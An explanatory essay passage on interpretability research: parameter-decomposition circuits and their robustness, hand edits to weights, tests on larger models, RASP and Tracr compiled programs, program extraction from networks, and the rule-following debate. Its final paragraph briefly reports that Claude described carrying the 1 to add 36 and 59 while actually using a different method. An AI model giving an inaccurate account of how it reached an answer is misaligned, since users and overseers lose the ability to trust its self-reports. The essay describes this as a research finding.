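These paths need only six pieces. With only those pieces, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than in the full model. They also work for "The lady lost". But if the search for harmful removals can restore some of the other pieces at chosen strengths, the probability falls below 0.0005. A circuit that withstands this search much better has 150 pieces, but the probability still drops to 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they don't include the parts that suppress competing words.

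A similar search for "The prince lost his crown" found 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the first circuit at the same positions. Without the adversarial search, six pieces were again enough. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with the six pieces from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to "his" unless something signals a female subject.

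In the bracket example, the model gives the closing ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". The circuit has 158 pieces. Attention in the second layer carries information about the opening bracket forward to "v", where it helps trigger a third-layer query for opening brackets and similar marks. When the researchers removed the third layer's attention output at "v", the probability of ">" fell to 0.02 while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer matched its type to the opening one.

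Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the second layer's attention output pieces from the circuit. With only the remaining necessary pieces switched on, the probability of ">" stayed near 1. Under adversarial removals it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 they got by removing the same pieces from the full model. In this case the adversarial test was a much better guide to the full model's behavior. They think many published circuits have the same problem as their small ones, because researchers found them without an adversarial search.

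Even the large circuits are not complete algorithms. They record how strongly one piece affects another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, so one cannot compute the output from the circuit alone.

### Editing a piece by hand

A rank-one piece has separate directions for reading and writing, so one can change what it does without changing when it does it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece in the third layer's MLP block that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction $v$ and replaced its writing direction $u$:

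$$W' = W - u v^{\top} + u_{\text{new}} v^{\top}$$

The new direction raises the score of the letter "o", so the model turns emoticons into surprised faces, ":o". Colons have many other uses, so always writing "o" after a colon would have damaged ordinary text.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to a matrix. They measured each edit's side effects on predictions near the emoticon and in the rest of the data. LoRA with 10 training examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit near the emoticon but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it had fewer in both places. They also say they picked a task that suited their method, since the model happened to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The experiment shows that editing a piece can control the model's behaviour, but not that it does so better than ordinary training.

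*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a later, more precise edit. Its method decomposes only the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs needs and leaves the rest in one large remainder. In a 12-layer model, the method found 248 pieces that complete two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the writing directions within two pairs of these pieces and adjusted their strength. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions for most other text barely changed.

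The result is fairly strong evidence that the pieces hold the two associations, because training had not prepared them for such a swap and the researchers tried no other pairs. But short memorised phrases are an easy case, as Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge. Sharkey also helped develop VPD, so this isn't an independent test.

### Whether the pieces are real parts

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network has parts it uses on some inputs and not on others. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted because without such parts there would be nothing to separate. If the parts are real, one might expect repeated decompositions of the same model to find the same ones.

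Pieces from one VPD run had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28 with their closest counterparts in a run with different random starting values. Identical pieces would score 1, and untrained pieces scored 0.01. Compared separately, the pieces' reading and writing directions matched better, at 0.52 and 0.48. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type, but those trained, like VPD, on the final output scored only 0.44 or 0.35.

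Some of this variation may be harmless. A matrix that copies a two-dimensional state unchanged, for example, is the sum of two rank-one pieces in endlessly many ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

In this case only the sum of the pieces is meaningful, so researchers would have to group them before comparing. But when Bushnaq and colleagues compared groups instead of single pieces, the similarity was still only 0.32. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, and that faithfulness to the computation matters more than agreement between runs. This is reasonable, but if they are right, a single run shows only one acceptable way to divide the algorithm into parts.

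The division also depends on what counts as simple. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is. They substitute low rank and infrequent use, and see no reason to think these are the best substitutes.

When the researchers posted *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the method relies on parts that matter for few tokens, whereas the most important circuits probably matter for many. One author replied that the method had found the pair behind attention to recent tokens, which the model uses almost everywhere, but conceded that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every token. In theory, training should still separate two very common circuits, unless the model always uses them together.

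That exception matters because, if the small matrix's only inputs were multiples of (2, 0), $P$ and $Q$ would always act in the same proportion, and $R$ alone could replace them. Vigouroux and Sharkey saw signs of such merging in the four-layer model. Their targeted method found 77 pieces for the numpy and pandas lines, but those lines use 1,708 pieces of the full decomposition.

Backup mechanisms cause the opposite problem, where the method can miss a real part of the algorithm. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number in two attention layers, either of which was enough. The decomposition missed many of the attention pieces because the output stays correct when only one layer does the copying. Someone trying to erase a fact from a language model with backup heads might therefore delete only one of the places that store it.

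Tests on toy networks with known mechanisms support the method. One of the main claims for it is that it can separate a circuit's logic from the interference between overlapping directions, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this in a network where the interference is known.

### Tests on larger models

On LessWrong, the researchers called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. The first outside test on larger models, by Cao and colleagues in September 2026, was discouraging. They applied VPD and their own rival method to one matrix in each of three models. In one test, they gave a language model five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

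| Model | VPD: odd text found | Rival: odd text found | VPD: precision of edits | Rival: precision of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

The last two columns measure how well removing selected pieces changes one chosen feature without changing others, relative to removing random pieces. A value of 1 means no better than random. By this measure, VPD's pieces were useless for targeted edits in all three models.

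This result isn't conclusive, because VPD needs a lot of tuning for each new model and its designers meant it to decompose all the matrices together. The editing test also measures features at the output of the chosen matrix, where the rival method learns but VPD doesn't. But when Cao and colleagues gave VPD an extra training signal there, its scores in the two larger models hardly improved. Counting a piece as active only above a minimum importance, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done, didn't help in those models either. So the good results from the four-layer model may not carry over to models with billions of weights.

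The rival method ties each piece to a feature in the activations, so that the piece is active only when the feature is. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which avoids sending a training signal through the later layers. The method relies more on assumptions about features than VPD does. Cao and colleagues left out the adversarial removals after finding that they had mixed or negative effects.

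They also used their method to decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, the model with the well-known circuit for choosing a name. The method used no information about that circuit, but it found pieces that match several of the circuit's steps. In one of the inhibition heads, removing one query piece and one key piece from the weights substantially weakened the head's usual attention. The match isn't perfect, since one piece in an induction head responds to the token after any name, while the circuit needs the token after "John".

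## How a learned algorithm differs from a written program

Even a complete inventory of a network's parts would not look like source code. Take the small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 by a trigonometric procedure. One line of Python does the same job:

```python
def add(a, b): return (a + b) % 113
```

The `%` sign takes the remainder, so `add(70, 60)` returns 17. For whole numbers from 0 to 112 the two give the same answers, but they differ in most other ways:

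| Question | The line of code | The trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the steps? | A programmer | Training, within an architecture that people chose |
| Does a machine read a text of instructions? | Yes | No, it multiplies activations by weights |
| Do variables have names and fixed places? | Yes, `a` and `b` | Researchers find and name them afterwards |
| How does it branch and repeat? | With commands such as `if` and `while` | It runs every layer once for each token |
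| Are the steps exact? | Yes | Approximately, and the highest score wins |
| What counts as an error? | A departure from what the programmer intended | A wrong answer, but nobody specified the steps |

### Steps, instructions and variables

The programmer decided to add first and take the remainder second. People chose the network's architecture and training data, but nobody chose the cosine procedure that training found. The choice of architecture and data can still affect which procedure training finds. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to output the larger of the last two numbers in a list. The networks normally did this by arithmetic in their MLP blocks. When the researchers removed those blocks, the networks learned to copy the larger number with an attention head instead.

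Python translates the line into a handful of instructions (load `a`, load `b`, add, load 113, take the remainder, return the result), and another program, the interpreter, carries them out in order. Weights are similar in that the forward pass is also a fixed, general program whose behaviour depends on stored numbers. But each Python instruction has the same documented meaning in every program, and a programmer can change the modulus to 59 by editing one number. No single weight in the network holds 113. The modulus is reflected in the spacing of the numbers around each circle, so changing it would mean replacing at least the embedding and the output weights. People can edit weights by hand, but they first have to find out what those weights do.

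Researchers also have to infer a learned algorithm's variables from the network's activations. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. If an activation only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, it probably stores a whole number, because the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, and subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5. In the networks they studied, the same activations usually stored several whole numbers, along directions that were not at right angles. Michaud and colleagues suggest that training produces such messy encodings because there are many more of them than tidy ones.

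### Branches and loops

An `if` statement makes a program run some instructions and skip others. An ordinary transformer skips nothing. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained to find the larger of two numbers computed

$$\max(x, y) = y + \text{ReLU}(x - y)$$

A network can compute the larger of two numbers, a and b, as b + ReLU(a − b). For 5 and 3 this gives 3 + 2 = 5, and for 3 and 5 it gives 5 + 0 = 5. The network does the subtraction both times, and ReLU replaces the result with zero when it is negative.

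Loops are a more serious difference. A programmer can write a `while` loop without knowing how many times it will repeat, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers per token. Some tasks that seem to need a loop can be done without one. For example, adding a long list of 0s and 1s modulo 2 only requires knowing whether the number of ones is odd, and attention can gather information from the whole list at once. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found that one layer was enough for this in practice.

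Other tasks seem to need their steps in sequence. Li and colleagues also trained transformers to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division each time. With 3 as the starting number and 77 as the divisor, the results are 9, 4, 16 and 25. If each layer could do one squaring, a 12-layer network could do 12 before answering. On tasks of this kind, transformers that answered immediately either needed a great many layers or failed.

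They did much better when they wrote down intermediate results. A model can write 9, read it back as a new token, and use the same layers to compute 4. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ intermediate tokens can compute anything a circuit of $T$ logic gates can, provided its vectors grow slightly with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the benefit depends on the number of tokens written. For an input of $n$ tokens, writing about $\log n$ tokens (10 or so for an input of 1,000) adds little. Writing about $n$ tokens lets a transformer imitate any finite-state machine, and if the number can grow as any fixed power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These results concern somewhat idealised transformers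 and partly rest on standard conjectures. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues describe text generation as an "outer loop" around the network. In one task, the model is given two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and a stop token. One procedure is to write the first number, then keep adding one to the last number written, and stop after reaching the second. This is close to a `while` loop, because it runs until the network outputs the stop token. Models trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers could count almost perfectly through sequences of 150.

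Looped transformers repeat their layers. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) constructs networks that can run the same computation either by writing tokens or by repeating layers. *Beyond the Training Horizon* examines two designs, one that ties the number of rounds to the length of the input and one that lets the user choose it, so neither decides when to stop based on the contents of the computation. Looped language models tend to need substantially more computation to train than comparable ordinary ones, according to *Solve the Loop* (2026).

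### Exactness and errors

Python adds whole numbers of any size exactly. The network has no tokens for numbers above 112, and within its range it only has to give the right answer a higher score than the other 112 candidates. Michaud and colleagues call networks "fuzzy and continuous" and programs "precise and discrete", so converting one into the other requires rounding. Zhang and colleagues extracted a program for finding the larger of two numbers. With its coefficients rounded to two decimals, the raw program returns 4.98 for 3 and 5. They got the exact formula with ReLU only after simplifying the program algebraically.

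If a programmer types 112 instead of 113, the computer executes the line as written, and we still call it a bug because we know what the programmer wanted. Nobody designed the steps of a trained network. Only the training examples show what anyone wanted, and they don't include intermediate steps. A wrong sum is an error at the task, but whether it is also an error in the procedure depends, as with the equality network, on which description we choose. The philosopher Saul Kripke made a related point about calculating machines in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), arguing that a machine's physical behaviour cannot settle whether it has malfunctioned, because that depends on the program its designer had in mind.

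### Programs compiled into weights

Weights don't have to come from training. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose commands correspond to parts of a transformer. The command `select` compares pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. Together they act like an attention head. Other commands change the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because transformers have none.

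This RASP program sorts a list without repeated numbers. It follows one by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, with new variable names and one correction:

```
lower  = select(tokens, tokens, <)
rank   = selector_width(lower)
match  = select(rank, indices, ==)
result = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

Suppose the list is 30, 10, 20. Positions start at 0, and every position can read every other, including later ones.

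1. The first line marks the smaller numbers for each number. For 30 these are 10 and 20, for 10 there are none, and for 20 there is only 10.
2. The second line counts the marks, which gives 2, 0 and 1. These are the numbers' positions in the sorted list.
3. The third line finds the number that belongs in each position. The second number belongs in position 0, the third in position 1 and the first in position 2.
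4. The last line fetches those numbers: 10, 20, 30.

The original has `<=` in the first line, so it also counts each number itself. The positions would then be 3, 1 and 2, leaving position 0 empty. We can call this a mistake because Lindner and colleagues say that the line should count smaller numbers and that positions start at 0, whereas a trained network comes with no statement of what its parts should do.

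In most languages, a program would sort a list by going through it item by item. *TracrBench* (2024) points out that RASP's method of comparing all the items at once would be inefficient in an ordinary language but is straightforward for a transformer.

Tracr is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It works out which operations depend on which, builds an attention head or MLP block for each, and arranges them in layers. Each variable has directions in the residual stream reserved for it. In the sorting network, the first attention layer and MLP block compute `rank`, the second attention layer moves the numbers, and the last MLP block does nothing.

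Explicit instructions can therefore be turned into weights. In the compiled network, a person chose the steps, the variables have names and fixed places, and a specification exists. Yet the network doesn't read any instructions when it runs, and its depth is fixed. Those two differences from ordinary code come from the transformer architecture. A learned network also lacks named variables and a specification, which is a result of training.

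Even a little training can disturb this order. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream of the sorting network into fewer dimensions by training a single matrix and freezing all other weights. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled network had used a separate direction for each possible target position, while the compressed one apparently stored the position as a single number. The compiler's labels for the directions were no longer reliable.

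In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can write working weights directly in its reply. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, in which Astra wrote networks that play a version of the video game Breakout. One network had 815 non-zero weights out of 20,486, with a median size of 10. Ordinary training makes nearly all the weights non-zero, with a median size of 0.08. When Astra wrote networks to recognise handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program, the networks were right 49.6% of the time on average, compared with 96.7% for a trained network of the same shape. Training can find weights for tasks where no person or language model can specify the steps.

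### Recovering programs from networks

A transformer trained on a task that RASP can solve doesn't necessarily learn the RASP solution. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention of trained transformers with the RASP programs they had written, and *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the similarity varied and was only partial for reversing a list. Researchers have to extract a network's program, if it has one, to find out what it is.

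The easiest networks to turn into programs are those that were compiled from programs in the first place. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to translate the weights of such networks back into RASP. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the architecture so that each attention head copies a single value and each part of an MLP block combines two numbers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompiled small transformers with an ordinary design and ordinary training.

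| Study | Networks | Success rate | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurnherr and Riesen | Compiled by Tracr | 73% of 1,000 | Same outputs as the original program |
| Goworek and colleagues | Written by language models | 4 of 4 | Same move as the network in every game state tried |
| Zhang and colleagues | Trained, with a special architecture | 20 of 24 whole-number tasks | Always solves the task |
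| Michaud and colleagues | Trained recurrent networks | 32 of 62 tasks | Always solves the task |
| Huang and colleagues | Trained transformers that handle longer inputs | 8 of 8 algorithmic tasks, 9 of 14 formal languages | Agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that their set of mathematical operations could not express, and Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that their networks had not learned perfectly. The tests also define errors differently. In two of the studies, the program has to solve the task, but in two others it has to behave like the network, including its mistakes. Two of the four networks that Goworek and colleagues decompiled played Breakout badly, and the programs extracted from them played equally badly.

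Compiled weights are much easier to read than trained ones because, as Thurnherr and Riesen note, they are sparse and regular, while training produces dense, unstructured weights. Even so, when they used a network to translate compiled weights back into programs, only 26% of the recovered programs were identical to the originals, and that network had about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it translated.

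Michaud and colleagues recovered a familiar procedure from a network trained to add binary numbers. These lines are the core of the program:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the next two digits, `b` is the carry, and `^` means XOR. If all three are 1, the new digit and the new carry are both 1, as in column addition. The `for` loop around these lines came from a template, because a recurrent network is designed to repeat the same step for every item. The researchers could prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length, which testing could not have shown about the network. The proof applies to the network only as far as the network matches the program.

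The method did worse on modular addition. It recovered a program that keeps a running total modulo 3 but none for moduli 4 through 8, although the networks solved all of these tasks perfectly. In general, the method failed when noise in a network's states put wrong entries into the extracted table of steps, or when the network used continuous quantities instead of whole numbers.

Huang and colleagues first translate a network into a program in a dialect of RASP, with every path through the network becoming part of the program. The translation is exact if linear steps can replace the network's rescaling steps. For networks that find the most common character in a text, the translation of a one-layer network had 56 lines and that of a four-layer network had 16,201,616. The researchers then removed everything that had little effect on the output, which left three lines in both cases. The shortened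 program counts how often each character occurs and gives the most frequent one the highest score. A program that faithfully describes a network can be as hard to read as the weights, so most of the work is shortening it.

The sorting program extracted from the network, unlike the one above, repeatedly looks for the smallest number larger than the last one written. After reading 10, 15, 4, 9, the network writes 4, then 9, then 10, then 15. The network had to write its answer one token at a time, which probably favours a procedure that loops through the output.

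Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They recovered no programs for the six tasks on which no network could handle the longer inputs, and conclude that such networks probably don't contain short programs. This fits a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that transformers tend to handle longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. But the method also failed for five languages on which the networks did handle longer inputs, so failing to recover a program doesn't prove that the network lacks one. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, but they think it might contain such programs for particular tasks.

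### Following a rule and fitting one

Something can behave as a rule describes without following the rule, as a planet does when its orbit fits the law of gravity. A cook, by contrast, reads a recipe and follows it. In the 1980s, psychologists and linguists argued about whether people form the English past tense by following rules or whether rules only describe the result. Children who already say "came" often start to say "comed", which looks like evidence that they have learned a rule to add "-ed".

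In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) reproduced this pattern with a network that turned the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. It had 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden layer. They trained it first on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network began to make errors like "comed" and later largely recovered. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without containing a statement of that rule.

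Pinker and Prince (1988) replied in *On Language and Connectionism* that the errors came from the sudden flood of regular verbs in the training data, which children don't experience. Because the network received only sounds, it could not give different past tenses to "ring" and "wring". It also produced odd blends for some new verbs, such as "membled" for "mailed", whereas a rule that adds "-ed" applies to any verb. They favoured a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones. They argued that if a better network contained that rule, it would show how a brain might carry out the rule but would not replace the rule.

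Smolensky (1988) took a position between these two in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*. He accepted that people sometimes follow explicit rules, as beginners do when they recite the steps of a new skill, but held that intuitive skill comes from a network whose exact laws are equations about its units. Symbolic rules describe the network's behaviour only approximately, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. The addition transformer fits this view fairly well, because its neurons only approximate the trigonometric formulas. The three-line program for finding the most common character is closer to Pinker and Prince's view.

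The participants could not intervene on the states inside a child's brain. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers have almost unlimited experimental access to artificial networks, so some parts of the dispute are now testable. Suppose a language model writes "walked" and "went":

- If one of its internal variables marks verbs as regular, moving that state from a sentence with "walk" into one with "go" should produce "goed".
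- If regular verbs use a rule and irregular ones use memory, removing some parts should harm one group much more than the other. Ablations have already separated copying from recall in small transformers trained to do both.
- If the rule is general, the same parts should handle made-up verbs.

Rumelhart and McClelland's network needs no such experiment. Without a hidden layer, it had no place for an intermediate variable of this kind.

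Other parts of the dispute depend on what counts as following a rule. If following a rule requires reading a statement of it, the sorting network that Tracr compiled doesn't follow its own program, even though a person wrote every step. If it only requires that the network's states and their effects match the steps of the rule, both compiled and trained networks can follow rules. People also have to decide how close the match must be and which ways of translating states into variables to allow. Geiger and colleagues warn that a looser translation may lead us to attribute too many representations to a system, since what a state represents depends partly on the algorithm we think it belongs to.

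A language model can come closer to the cook than any of these networks. When it reads instructions in its prompt and writes out each step, the written rule guides what it does next. But a model can also state a rule without using it. For example, Claude described carrying the 1 to add 36 and 59, but it had used a different method.
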